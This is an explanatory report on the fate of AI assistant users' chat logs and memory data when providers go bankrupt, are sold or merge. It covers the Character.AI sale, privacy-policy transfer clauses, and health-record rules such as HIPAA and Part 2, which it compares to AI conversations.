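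Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. They said it would cover the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with location-related data and the internal risk scores that the company assigned to users it flagged. Users have never seen their scores and could not correct them. The states argue that Character.AI promised not to sell users' data and that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws apply in bankruptcy too. Walsh's ruling supports the second argument.

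Smirks and Pangs won the auction on improved terms. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash came to $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Even if the brand, the app and the models were worth nothing, the price would come to less than $2 for each of the roughly 19 million American accounts not registered to minors. TTAM paid about $23 per customer for 23andMe.

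Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says that users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories. The Federal Trade Commission took the same position in Toysmart, and the argument has some merit, because many users would be upset to lose a companion they had talked to for years. But the Commission also insisted that the buyer take on the old privacy promises. Character.AI calls Smirks and Pangs "committed" to its privacy standards, which protects users much less than a condition in the sale order that a court can enforce.

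The deal now excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which is a substantial concession. But the states also wanted to protect chats that adults wrote when they were minors, and an account whose owner turned 18 last month no longer counts as a minor's. Children who gave a false birth date would also count as adults unless the company had discovered their real age. Character.AI has not explained what will happen to the accounts excluded from the deal.

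The buyer also gets the company's models, which raises a separate problem. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have trained them on data it had no right to collect, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether that happened. Excluding a child's account from the sale would not remove the influence of her conversations on a model already trained on them. But a chatbot company loses users and staff during a pause, which can lower the sale price and leave less money for everyone it owes, including people with claims that it harmed them.

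The states had asked for nine conditions on any transfer of user data, but the company's standard sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Shannon could still include such conditions in his order.

### Old chats as training data

Some buyers want a failed company's conversations but not its business. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups close down, launched a service called Asset Hub to license their source code, emails and Slack messages, with identifying details removed. The firm had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each, Gizmodo reported, citing Forbes. One seller was the captioning company cielo24, which sold 13 years of Slack messages, work tickets and emails, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Google has offered the bankrupt airline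 Spirit $10 million for employees' data to train models.

The section 363(b)(1) test would rarely apply to these archives because it protects people who gave a company their details to buy something for personal use, not employees. A start-up that closes without filing for bankruptcy has no judge or US Trustee to satisfy. If its staff used an AI assistant at work and the company kept the logs, the archive could presumably include them too.

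Consumer conversations would attract buyers for the same reason, since they show how people talk to a machine. A seller could try to avoid the test by removing names first, but the text could still identify people, as with the 20 million ChatGPT logs. A buyer of training data would also not be bound by a protective order.

A provider may also delete its users' data. Humane, which made a wearable assistant called the AI Pin, sold most of its technology to HP in 2025 for $116 million. It shut down the device's servers and told customers it would erase their remaining data. HP wanted the software and the engineers, so the user records had little value to the deal. Humane's customers were safer than Character.AI's mainly because nobody planned to keep their product running.

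### A bankruptcy, step by step

Suppose the woman who told her assistant about her diabetes had used one made by Lantern, a small company with three million users that owes its cloud supplier $40 million. Lantern's privacy policy allows it to transfer personal information in a sale of "all or part of its assets". When Lantern files for Chapter 11, its rights in her conversation log and memory store become part of the bankruptcy estate.

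Lantern tells the judge that it needs no ombudsman because its privacy policy permits transfers. If no state attorney general takes an interest, the judge may well agree. A rival assistant company bids $8 million for the whole business and agrees to keep the policy. A training-data firm bids $9 million for the logs and memories alone. Lantern can accept a lower bid if it is better in other ways, but its creditors will press for the extra million. If the policy did not include the words "or part", the judge would have more reason to find that it never allowed a sale of the logs by themselves.

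In April, Lantern emails its users about the sale. After reading the email, the woman deletes the original chat, but not the other copies of the diagnosis. Lantern erases deleted chats from its servers within 30 days. If the sale closes 12 days after she deletes the chat, it could still be on the servers when the buyer takes over, unless the judge orders Lantern to remove it first. If a family is suing Lantern over a suicide, the family's lawyers may also insist that Lantern preserve deleted chats.

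Suppose a rival buys Lantern, a bankrupt provider. The rival runs the service under Lantern's old policy until it amends the policy, which the policy allows. If a user later divorces, her husband's lawyer can subpoena the new owner for her data. If the rival trains models on users' chats and Lantern did not, she may be told of the change only in a routine email.

The cloud supplier might prefer to take over Lantern itself. Under a reorganisation plan, it could exchange the $40 million it is owed for Lantern's shares, and the data would stay with Lantern. There would be no sale for an ombudsman to examine, and the woman might never learn that her assistant had a new owner.

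If nobody will buy Lantern, the case could move to Chapter 7, where a trustee with little money must decide what to do with three million people's conversations. When a bankrupt hospital or clinic is in that situation, section 351 of the Bankruptcy Code requires the trustee to try to notify patients and insurers, give them a year to claim the records, and then destroy whatever is left. Congress has written no such procedure for an AI assistant's records.

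## What happens to users' data when a provider is bought or merges?

A solvent provider can sell itself without a bankruptcy judge's approval, and nobody appoints an ombudsman to represent its users. Competition authorities may review a large deal, but they mostly study its effect on prices and rivals. The structure of the deal determines whether conversation logs and memories move to another company.

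### Shares, assets and hiring deals

In a share purchase, the buyer pays the owners for their shares. The company keeps its contracts, debts and servers, so users' records stay with the legal entity that collected them. In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which assets it wants, such as the app and the user accounts, and the seller transfers them. According to *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026), Character.AI's pending sale is an asset purchase, and adults' chat histories would go to the buyer with the platform.

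Many large mergers work like share purchases. The buyer sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the target company and disappears. The target survives as the buyer's subsidiary, and its old shareholders receive cash or the buyer's shares.

Whether a buyer acquires shares or assets matters because many privacy rules apply only when a company discloses data to someone else. A share purchase arguably involves no disclosure, as JD Supra's *FTC Letter is a Reminder for All M&A Deals* points out. 23andMe used a similar argument when it moved its genetic data into a subsidiary and sold the shares. But a share purchase also protects users, because the company still exists and remains bound by its privacy promises and any preservation orders. A buyer of assets can often avoid the seller's obligations unless it agrees to take them on.

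A large company can also hire a start-up's key staff and license its technology without buying it. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites a warning from Britain's competition authority that some partnerships and investments may be designed to avoid merger rules. The users' records can then stay with the start-up, which has lost the people who built it. Google made a deal like this with Character.AI in 2024 and hired its founders, and two years later Character.AI was bankrupt.

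### What users have already agreed to

The change-of-control clauses in providers' privacy policies, which allow a sale in bankruptcy, also cover most acquisitions and mergers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and *US privacy policy* (2026) contain the same clause. *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, reproduces Anthropic's. *Your personal data may be sold or otherwise transferred* (WauLau, 2026), on a volunteer site that reviews terms of service, quotes the clause used by Perplexity, an AI search assistant.

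| Provider | Events the clause covers | Who may receive the data | Notice the clause promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Strategic transactions, reorganisation, bankruptcy, receivership, moving the service to another provider | The other side and its helpers during due diligence, then "a successor or affiliate" | None |
| Anthropic | Merger, corporate transaction, bankruptcy, other transfers of business assets | Not specified | None |
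| Perplexity | Any change of corporate control, including a restructuring, merger, asset sale or bankruptcy | A "prospective buyer, seller, new owner, or other relevant third party" | None |
| Google | Merger, acquisition, asset sale | Not specified | Before a different privacy policy applies |

Due diligence is a buyer's inspection of a company before committing to a deal. OpenAI and Perplexity both reserve the right to disclose personal data at that stage, so a rival could in principle look at users' records and then decide not to buy. Buyers seldom need to read individual chats to value a company, and careful lawyers keep chats out of the files buyers see, but neither company's clause requires this.

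OpenAI's policy also lets the company disclose personal data to its affiliates, which include any company that controls it, and the affiliates may use the data in ways consistent with the policy. A company that bought a controlling stake in OpenAI would immediately become an affiliate, and OpenAI could then give it users' conversations without relying on the change-of-control clause.

### What a new owner can change without a transfer

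Suppose a larger rival had bought the shares of Lantern, the imaginary assistant company, while it was still solvent. The records of the woman with diabetes would have stayed with Lantern, as they would under a reorganisation plan, and she might not have heard about the new owner.

But the rival could appoint Lantern's managers, who could rewrite its terms to allow training models on chats or selling advertising. Facebook has already changed its policy to cover the use of people's interactions with AI to personalise ads, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. A new owner of OpenAI would not need to change the terms to do this in the United States, because OpenAI already personalises ads for American users of its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. In Europe, OpenAI asks for consent before it uses past chats to choose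 ads, so a new owner would have to respect the answers users had given.

A sale may also change which governments can obtain users' data. If an American company bought a German assistant and left the servers in Frankfurt, American prosecutors with a warrant for users' chats could argue that the new parent controlled the data and so had to produce it under the CLOUD Act.

### The seller's promises

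In April 2014, two months after Facebook announced that it would buy the messaging service WhatsApp, Jessica Rich, the head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to both companies. WhatsApp had promised to collect and share less about its users than Facebook did, and Rich warned that WhatsApp had to keep those promises whoever owned it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Acquisitions Don't Nullify Prior Privacy Promises* (2014) presented her warning as a caution to other companies.

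Rich said Facebook and WhatsApp needed users' affirmative consent before making any material change to how they used data WhatsApp had already collected. For data collected later, she only recommended giving users a chance to opt out. If the companies broke the promises, they might violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, and perhaps a 2011 settlement over Facebook's earlier privacy failures.

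The FTC repeated the principle for mergers in general in 2015, in a post excerpted in the Benton Institute's *Mergers and privacy promises*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads the FTC's past cases as rejecting the defence that the seller's policy reserved a right to change the terms, since a change can be unfair even if a broadly worded policy allowed it. The law firm ZwillGen reports that in ordinary mergers the agency has made demands similar to those it makes in bankruptcies such as Toysmart's.

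In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company may break the law if it starts to train AI on customers' data, or to share that data, and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. One precedent was its case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, which had rewritten its policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them. Another, from 2023, was against a genetic-testing company that had widened its sharing of data people had already given it.

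These statements give users limited protection. Rich's letter and the AI warning came from the agency's staff, and both cases ended in settlements, so neither produced a court ruling that binds a buyer. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. The principle also holds the buyer only to what the seller promised, so it does little for users whose provider reserved the right to train on their chats and share them with affiliates.

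Memory makes it hard to separate old data from new. If Lantern's software rewrites the woman's memory summary a week after the new terms take effect, it creates a new note from old conversations. The new owner could call the note newly collected data, for which notice might be enough. The better argument is that she disclosed the diagnosis in it under the old promises, but the FTC has not addressed the point. JD Supra describes opt-in consent as "nearly impossible to obtain" in many cases, so the new owner would have a strong reason to treat the note as new data.

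### California and Europe

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets consumers stop a business from selling their personal information, but it doesn't count a transfer as a sale when the other company takes control of all or part of the business. Otherwise, each user could keep their records out of a merger. The new owner must use the information consistently with the Act. Before making a change that is materially inconsistent with the promises made when the seller collected the data, it must notify users prominently enough that they can exercise their choices. The Act does not excuse retroactive changes that would violate the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices. Since 2025, a buyer must also respect opt-outs that users gave the seller.

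If a Californian does nothing when her AI provider merges, her data passes to the new owner. She can ask the new owner to delete it, but she has to know that the provider has a new owner.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no exemption for mergers. In an asset deal, the buyer becomes responsible for the data and needs its own lawful basis for holding it. Companies usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their reasons against the rights of the people concerned. Perplexity claims this basis in its change-of-control clause. The buyer must also tell people who it is and what it will do with their data, normally within a month.

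A company cannot rely on legitimate interests to process data about health, religion, sexual life and a few other sensitive subjects. German data protection authorities have therefore told companies that they need customers' explicit consent to pass on such data in an asset deal, though for ordinary customer data it can be enough to give customers time to object. Conversation logs contain both kinds of data, so a provider would have to find every chat that mentions a sensitive subject, such as an illness, or ask all its users for consent. A share purchase avoids the problem at first, because the same company remains responsible for the data. But the regulation does not treat a corporate group as one company, so Lantern would need a lawful basis to send her chats to its new parent.

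### How long WhatsApp's promise lasted

Facebook completed its purchase of WhatsApp in October 2014. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and details of how they used the service with Facebook, partly to improve the ads they saw. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for ads, but Facebook would still receive the data for other purposes, such as fighting spam.

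Rich had told the companies to get affirmative consent for data they already held, but WhatsApp gave existing users a deadline for opting out. The American privacy group EPIC (2016) and the Center for Digital Democracy complained to the FTC, which announced no action in response.

After European authorities objected, Facebook suspended the use of WhatsApp data for advertising in Europe in late 2016. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying during the merger review that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services, although Facebook staff knew this was possible.

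In January 2021 WhatsApp asked users to accept a new policy by 8 February or lose access. So many people moved to rival apps that WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May. It said it would still respect the choices of those who had opted out in 2016, but people who had joined since then never had that choice. In 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, began putting ads in WhatsApp, whose founders had promised never to have any.

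One deal, by a buyer that made its money from advertising, cannot show how every owner will behave. But the FTC had warned both companies by name, and Facebook was already under a settlement order, so the promise to WhatsApp's users had better protection than most. Those users were also less exposed than users of an AI assistant. By 2016 WhatsApp encrypted messages so that neither company could read them, and Facebook received phone numbers and usage data, whereas the buyer of an AI provider can get the conversations themselves.

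### What AI companies have told their users

Limitless sold a pendant that records and transcribes its wearer's conversations. When Meta bought the company in December 2025, Limitless's chief executive offered customers a free subscription and support through 2026 (Siroker, 2025, *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*). Anyone who wanted to keep using the pendant had to accept a new privacy policy and new terms. In the European Union, Britain, Brazil, China, Israel, South Korea and Turkey, the service ended immediately. Customers there had two weeks, until 19 December, to download their transcripts before Limitless permanently deleted their accounts.

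Elsewhere, customers could export or delete everything at any time. Siroker promised that their data would "remain safe" whether or not they kept using the pendant, but he set no date for erasing the records of customers who ignored the announcement. Other people whose words the pendants had transcribed had no accounts through which to delete the transcripts.

Amazon agreed to buy Bee, which makes a similar wristband, in July 2025. Under Bee's policy at the time, users could delete their data whenever they wanted, and the company promised not to keep audio or train AI on it. But the app kept what its software learned about the wearer. In such a product, a promise about recordings doesn't protect these stored memories, which another company would find easiest to use.

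Users of Humane's AI Pin had the shortest notice. When Humane sold most of its technology to HP, it gave them ten days to download their data before deleting it on 28 February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). According to Biometric Update's *Humane is bricking AI Pins following $116M HP buyout*, only people still within the 90-day return window could get a refund. The deletion protected users' privacy, but their pins stopped working.

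The companies behind X and Grok have changed owners several times, with no action needed from users. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. His AI company, xAI, acquired X in March 2025, which put the social network's data and the Grok models in the same company, according to The AI Track's *SpaceX and xAI Merge in Deal Valuing Company at Over $1 Trillion*. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). Each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 SpaceX shares, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*. Such a deal does not require users' records to move, so it gives the company no legal reason to set users a deadline.

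Data can also flow to the AI company. Value The Markets' *SpaceX's Strategic Acquisition of xAI* reports that the updated privacy policy of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, allows it to use customers' data to train AI unless they opt out. A broadband customer's data may therefore help train a chatbot she has never used. SpaceX has since announced a $60 billion purchase of the coding assistant Cursor, again paid in shares, according to Barchart (2026).

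### The deal that came undone

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as sorting job applications or building websites. Meta bought it on 29 December 2025. In its announcement, Manus told customers that its top priority was to avoid disrupting them, but it did not mention their data. Four months later, China's state planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to withdraw the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Manus had Chinese origins but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta then put up a data firewall between itself and Manus, according to Barchart.

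On 11 August 2026, Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would delete everything certain users had created since the day Meta bought it. Those users could back up their data until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August and restore it two days later. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" without naming them.

Manus' *Service Change Overview* divided users into three types. For one type, Manus would delete both the account and the work, and the account could be restored only from a separate account file. Manus promised to email that file to anyone who forgot to make it, but users had to back up their work themselves. People who logged in only through Facebook had to add another way to log in before backing up. In a shared team account, only the owner could make a backup that Manus would later accept.

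The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many users were affected, and that nobody had explained what stayed at Meta after eight months together. The article also gives the deadline as 24 August, a day after the backup window closed. A user who relied on that date could have lost her work.

The deletion removed records from Manus's own service, but users could not check whether Meta had copied those records or learned from them. Users would have the same problem if an American regulator undid a merger between two assistant companies a year after it happened.

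### Buyers from hostile countries

American law is stricter when the buyer comes from a country the government considers hostile. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies tied to them, access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans. The threshold for health data is 10,000 people, and the rule applies even if names are removed. It has no category for chatbot conversations, but a log in which people describe their illnesses could well count as health data.

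The form of the deal matters here too. The rule forbids an American company to sell such data to a Chinese buyer. But it treats the purchase of a stake in the company as an investment, which it allows if the company meets security requirements meant to keep the data away from the investor.

A 2024 statute also bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, including private communications, to companies that hostile countries control. It defines a broker as a business that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. That definition would cover a training-data firm that bought and resold users' chats, but not a provider that sold its own users' chats.

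The main check on share purchases is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that can impose conditions on foreign takeovers or recommend that the president block them. It can also review some minority stakes in companies that hold sensitive data on more than a million people, and it can act after a deal has closed. The Chinese company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without submitting the purchase for review, and in 2019 the committee made it agree to sell the app. By then, Reuters reported, Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to users' private messages and HIV status.

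## What do the rules on health records achieve, and where do they fail?

If a clinic had held the HIV results that Grindr's users entered in the app, federal law would have limited who could see them. American law protects medical records more closely than almost any other personal data, mainly through the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). HIPAA does much more to stop a hospital from selling patient records than to stop the police from reading them.

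### Who has to obey HIPAA

HIPAA binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and the doctors, hospitals and pharmacies that send claims electronically. It also binds their business associates, the contractors that handle patient data for them. Most of HIPAA's limits are in the Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2000 after Congress missed its own deadline for writing privacy standards.

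Whether the Privacy Rule protects a fact depends on who holds it. The doctor who diagnosed the woman with diabetes must follow the rule. OpenAI does not have to follow it when she types the diagnosis into ChatGPT, because the company is neither a health care body nor a business associate, as JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains.

OpenAI becomes a business associate when it signs a contract with a hospital that makes it one. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* offers such terms for ChatGPT Enterprise and for a version of its developer service that retains no data. Without the contract, OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids customers to use its services with protected patient data. So HIPAA applies if a doctor pastes a patient's notes into the hospital's ChatGPT to draft a letter, but not if the patient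 pastes that letter into her own account.

### What OpenAI's health feature promises

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can import medical records, test results and data from services such as Apple Health. The company said it would suggest that users move health conversations there for "additional protections", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* Hannah van Kolfschooten, a digital health law researcher at the University of Basel, told The Verge that OpenAI's terms promised to keep the data confidential and not train on it, but that the company could change those terms.

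OpenAI's current promise is narrower. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training its main models or targeting ads on data synced from a connected account. But OpenAI may use conversations that refer to this data to improve its models, unless the user has turned model improvement off. If the woman connects her clinic, OpenAI will not train its main models on the imported blood-sugar result, but if she asks what the result means, it may train on the exchange, including the number.

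If memory is on, these conversations can also create memories that shape her other chats. Like OpenAI's general privacy policy, the notice allows the company to disclose her data in a business transaction or to comply with a legal obligation. Sara Geoghegan of the privacy group EPIC told The Record that sharing records with ChatGPT Health removes their HIPAA protection. That applies only to OpenAI's copy, and the clinic must still protect the original. A legal opponent who cannot get the file from the clinic can therefore try to get it from OpenAI.

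### What a litigant needs

Section 164.512 of the Privacy Rule, the eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, covers legal process. In response to a court order, a hospital may disclose only what the order expressly authorises. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a court order, the hospital normally needs written assurance that the lawyer has taken one of two steps.

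The lawyer can try to notify the patient in writing, with enough detail for her to object. The hospital then waits until the time for objections has passed and the court has resolved any she made. Or the lawyer can show that the parties have agreed on a protective order and presented it to the court, or that the lawyer has asked the court for one. The order must bar the parties from using the records outside the case and require them to return or destroy every copy when the case ends.

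Because the lawyer can choose either option, the patient may never hear of the subpoena. Under the second option, the hospital can disclose the records before the judge has granted the order. Still, both options give a patient more protection than the law gives a ChatGPT user, who depends on OpenAI's promise to notify her where it can.

### What the police need

HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a hospital give police a patient's records in response to a warrant, a court order or a grand jury subpoena. An agency's own administrative demand also suffices if the information is relevant, the request is reasonably limited and de-identified data would not be enough. The rule does not require a warrant or notice to the patient. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant for conversations, so on paper a chat about diabetes has more protection from the police than a doctor's record of the disease. The Fourth Amendment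 may require more than HIPAA does.

A hospital may disclose some details without any legal process to help police identify or locate a suspect. These include a name, address, social security number, blood type, type of injury and time of treatment, but not DNA or dental records. By contrast, an official normally needs at least a subpoena to get a user's name from an email provider under the Stored Communications Act.

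HHS tried to tighten these rules after *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) allowed states to ban abortion. Its 2024 amendment barred disclosures meant to investigate or punish someone merely for seeking, providing or helping with lawful reproductive care. The hospital had to presume the care was lawful unless it had good evidence otherwise, and requesters often had to sign a statement that they had no forbidden purpose.

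Carmen Purl, a doctor with a walk-in clinic in Texas, sued over the amendment, arguing that it would obstruct her duty to report abuse. State child protection officials asked her clinic for records ten to twelve times a year, each time demanding a suspected victim's whole unredacted file. On 18 June 2025 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk struck down nearly all of the amendment nationwide, as the O'Neill Institute's *Purl's HIPAA Ruling Rolls Back Essential Reproductive Privacy Protections Nationwide* explains.

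In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas relied partly on a HIPAA provision that nothing in the statute may limit state laws on reporting child abuse or investigating threats to public health. Judge Kacsmaryk also held that HHS had unlawfully redefined "person" and "public health" and had claimed a power that Congress had not clearly given it. By then, HHS had new leadership and had stopped defending the substance of the amendment, which had been in force for less than a year. Any protection for AI conversations that rested on an agency's rule could disappear in the same way.

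### The stricter rules on addiction treatment

Separate federal regulations, known as Part 2, cover federally supported programmes that treat drug and alcohol addiction. In *Criminal Court Orders Authorizing Disclosure of SUD Treatment Records*, CoE-PHI, a centre that advises on health privacy, tells these programmes that an ordinary subpoena, warrant or court order does not release their records. It explains that people must feel safe seeking treatment.

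Under the eCFR's *Court Orders Authorizing Use and Disclosure*, anyone who wants the records without the patient's consent needs both a special court order, which permits disclosure, and a subpoena or similar demand, which compels it.

The wife in a custody dispute who told ChatGPT about her drinking would be much better protected if she had told a Part 2 programme instead. Her husband's lawyer would have to apply for the special order under a fictitious name for her, and she would have to receive notice and a chance to respond. The judge would hear the matter privately and could grant the order only if there were no other effective way to get the information and the public interest outweighed the harm to her and to treatment. Even then, the court could release her confidential statements only because of a threat to life or safety (including suspected child neglect), in connection with an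 extremely serious crime, or if she testified about them herself. Because suspected neglect is one of the exceptions, her husband would probably allege it.

To use the records against a patient in a criminal case, prosecutors must show that the crime is extremely serious, such as homicide, rape, armed robbery or child abuse. They must also show that the records are likely to be of substantial value and that other methods would not work. The judge must limit what they receive and the crime for which they may use it. The programme gets notice and a chance to appear with its own lawyer, but the patient need not be notified, so she depends on the programme to speak for her.

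Applied to AI conversations, this test would probably have kept the provider from handing over the Missouri student's questions about smashed windshields, or Bradley Heppner's about securities fraud. But the police didn't get either man's questions from the provider, so restricting the provider would have done little for them. The test would not have protected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations.

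Part 2 also lets officials get patients' records to investigate a clinic, but they cannot use those records to prosecute the patients. If contacting each patient is impractical, a court can allow notice through newspapers or broadcasts. An agency that finds it has received such records without the right order must stop using them, then seek an order, return them or destroy them within 120 days.

This strictness can interfere with medical care. Doctors complained for years that it kept a patient's addiction history from others who were treating her. In 2020 Congress made it easier to share the records for treatment with the patient's consent, but kept strict limits on their use in court.

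### Psychotherapy notes

One category in the Privacy Rule, psychotherapy notes, comes closer to a conversation log. These are a mental health professional's notes on what a patient said in a private session, kept separate from the rest of the patient's file. Most disclosures of them need the patient's specific authorisation. A lawyer's subpoena is not normally enough, even with notice or a request for a protective order, but a court order or warrant can be. In federal court, the privilege from *Jaffee* may also protect the notes.

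The definition of psychotherapy notes leaves out the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and summaries of progress, because other doctors and insurers need them. An AI memory store consists mostly of such summaries. The same rule for AI assistants would protect the long account of a user's bad month but not the one-line note that she has depression. The notes also lose their special protection if the therapist puts them in the main file, whereas a memory feature is useful because it carries facts from one conversation into others.

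### When a hospital is sold or fails

A hospital that merges or is sold can pass its patients' records to the buyer without their consent if HIPAA binds the buyer or will after the deal. The Privacy Rule counts the transaction, and the due diligence for it, as part of the hospital's ordinary operations. But the buyer cannot loosen the Privacy Rule by rewriting its terms of service, and the hospital cannot sell the files alone to a data company without each patient's authorisation. If the same rule had covered Lantern's logs, the training-data firm that bid $9 million for them could not have bought them without each user's authorisation.

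Part 2 comes much closer to the consent that Neil Richards proposed for 23andMe's customers. Section 2.19 of its regulations requires a programme that closes or is taken over to destroy its patient records or remove identifying details, unless a patient agrees in writing to a transfer. Records that other laws require the programme to keep are exempt, but they must stay sealed or encrypted until the required period ends. State laws typically require health care businesses to keep patient records for seven years, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, so the exception can cover many recent patients.

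Bankruptcy law also treats patients better than other customers. In 2005, when Congress created the consumer privacy ombudsman, it also created a patient care ombudsman. The court must have one appointed in every health care bankruptcy unless it finds one unnecessary, whereas Character.AI's users got an ombudsman only after the US Trustee and the states had pressed for one. *BAPCPA's Patient Care Ombudsman Requirements* (DeAngelis and Bridenhagen, 2008) describes the purpose as protecting patients' safety and welfare. The patient care ombudsman's job concerns the quality of care, not privacy, and the ombudsman cannot read confidential patient records unless the court approves in advance (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018).

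Section 351 applies only when a bankrupt hospital cannot afford to store patient records as the law requires. It gives patients a year to claim their records before the trustee destroys them. During the first 180 days, the trustee publishes a notice in newspapers and writes to each patient and insurer, according to Justia's *Disposal of patient records* (2019). Before destroying unclaimed records, the trustee must offer them to federal agencies, which can refuse them. A procedural rule, OpenJurist's *11 USC Appendix Rule 6011*, prohibits the published notices from identifying any patient.

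| Who wants the record | Ordinary medical record | Addiction-treatment record | ChatGPT conversation, including Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent in a civil case | Court order, or subpoena with notice or steps towards a protective order | Special court order after notice to the patient, and a subpoena | Subpoena, if the Stored Communications Act does not apply |
| Police investigating the person | Warrant, court order, grand jury subpoena or administrative demand | Special court order for an extremely serious crime, and a subpoena or similar demand | Warrant, under OpenAI's policy |
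| Buyer of the business | No consent needed if HIPAA will bind the buyer | Written consent, with an exception for legally required storage | No consent needed under OpenAI's terms |

### Washington's law for everyone else

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to cover health information outside HIPAA. It generally requires a company to get consent before collecting or sharing such data beyond what the requested service needs, and a signed authorisation before selling it. Users can have their data deleted, including from archives and backups, and the company must pass the request on to everyone it shared the data with. HIPAA gives patients no right to deletion and doesn't let them sue, whereas Washington residents, and others whose health data a company collects in the state, can sue under the Washington law, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s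 My Health My Data Act* (2025).

Washington's My Health My Data Act defines health data to include what a company infers from other information. Terms.Law's *MHMDA for AI health tools* argues that a chatbot therefore creates protected data whenever it responds to an ordinary prompt by suggesting a health condition. This reading fits the statute well and would cover the memory store, even a note that wrongly infers diabetes from a user's metformin prescription. OpenAI concedes that some information in ChatGPT Health may fall under the Act and a similar Nevada law. A diagnosis typed into an ordinary chat fits the definition just as well.

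No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI assistant. The first suit under it, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, filed in February 2025, concerns location and biometric data that could reveal that someone tried to get health care. Amazon denies the claims, according to News From The States. In May 2026 a Californian who had researched health matters in ChatGPT sued OpenAI, alleging that it sent users' conversation topics and email addresses to Meta and Google through tracking code. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) reports that her four counts include violations of federal and California wiretapping laws. Washington's Act would have fitted the facts better, but she would have had to show that OpenAI collected her data in Washington.

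The Act does little about the other threats. It doesn't require police or litigants to take any extra step before demanding data. It also doesn't count a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes on the Act's obligations, so the data can still reach a new owner. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that members of Congress proposed a ban in June 2026 on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban would protect Character.AI's users only if it covered the sale of a whole business.

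Washington has also passed a law on companion chatbots that takes effect on 1 January 2027. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* notes that the law lets users sue in the same way, so state courts may soon hear more cases about chatbots.

### What AI memory could borrow, and at what price

The cheapest part of the health-record rules to copy is the duty that passes to a record's new owner. If a law bound every buyer of conversation logs to the seller's privacy limits, users would not have to do anything, and creditors would bear the loss if a bidder who wanted to use the logs in other ways dropped out. In Lantern's case, that loss was $1 million, or about 33 cents for each of its three million users.

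Notifying the user before a civil subpoena would also be easy, because the provider already has the user's email address. A law for AI assistants should require both notice and a protective order, rather than let the lawyer choose between them. Notice is much harder when a court orders a provider to produce conversations in bulk. If one in a thousand of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations had drawn an objection, Judge Wang would have had 20,000 objections to consider. Part 2's rule for investigating a clinic would suit such cases better, because it would let lawyers use the logs to prove what the provider did but stop anyone from using them against the people who wrote them. The main drawback would be that evidence of unrelated wrongdoing found by chance could not be used.

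A disposal procedure like section 351's would have helped Lantern's users if nobody had bought the company. Storing text for a year costs far less than storing paper charts and X-rays, but someone would still have to pay to keep the text secure, and litigants could demand it in the meantime. If users were notified by email, 90 days might be long enough.

The special court order for police would have the biggest downside, because in fraud, harassment and other cases that are not "extremely serious", police would lose evidence they can now get with a warrant. Judges could easily hold a hearing on each government request for conversations, because OpenAI still receives so few.

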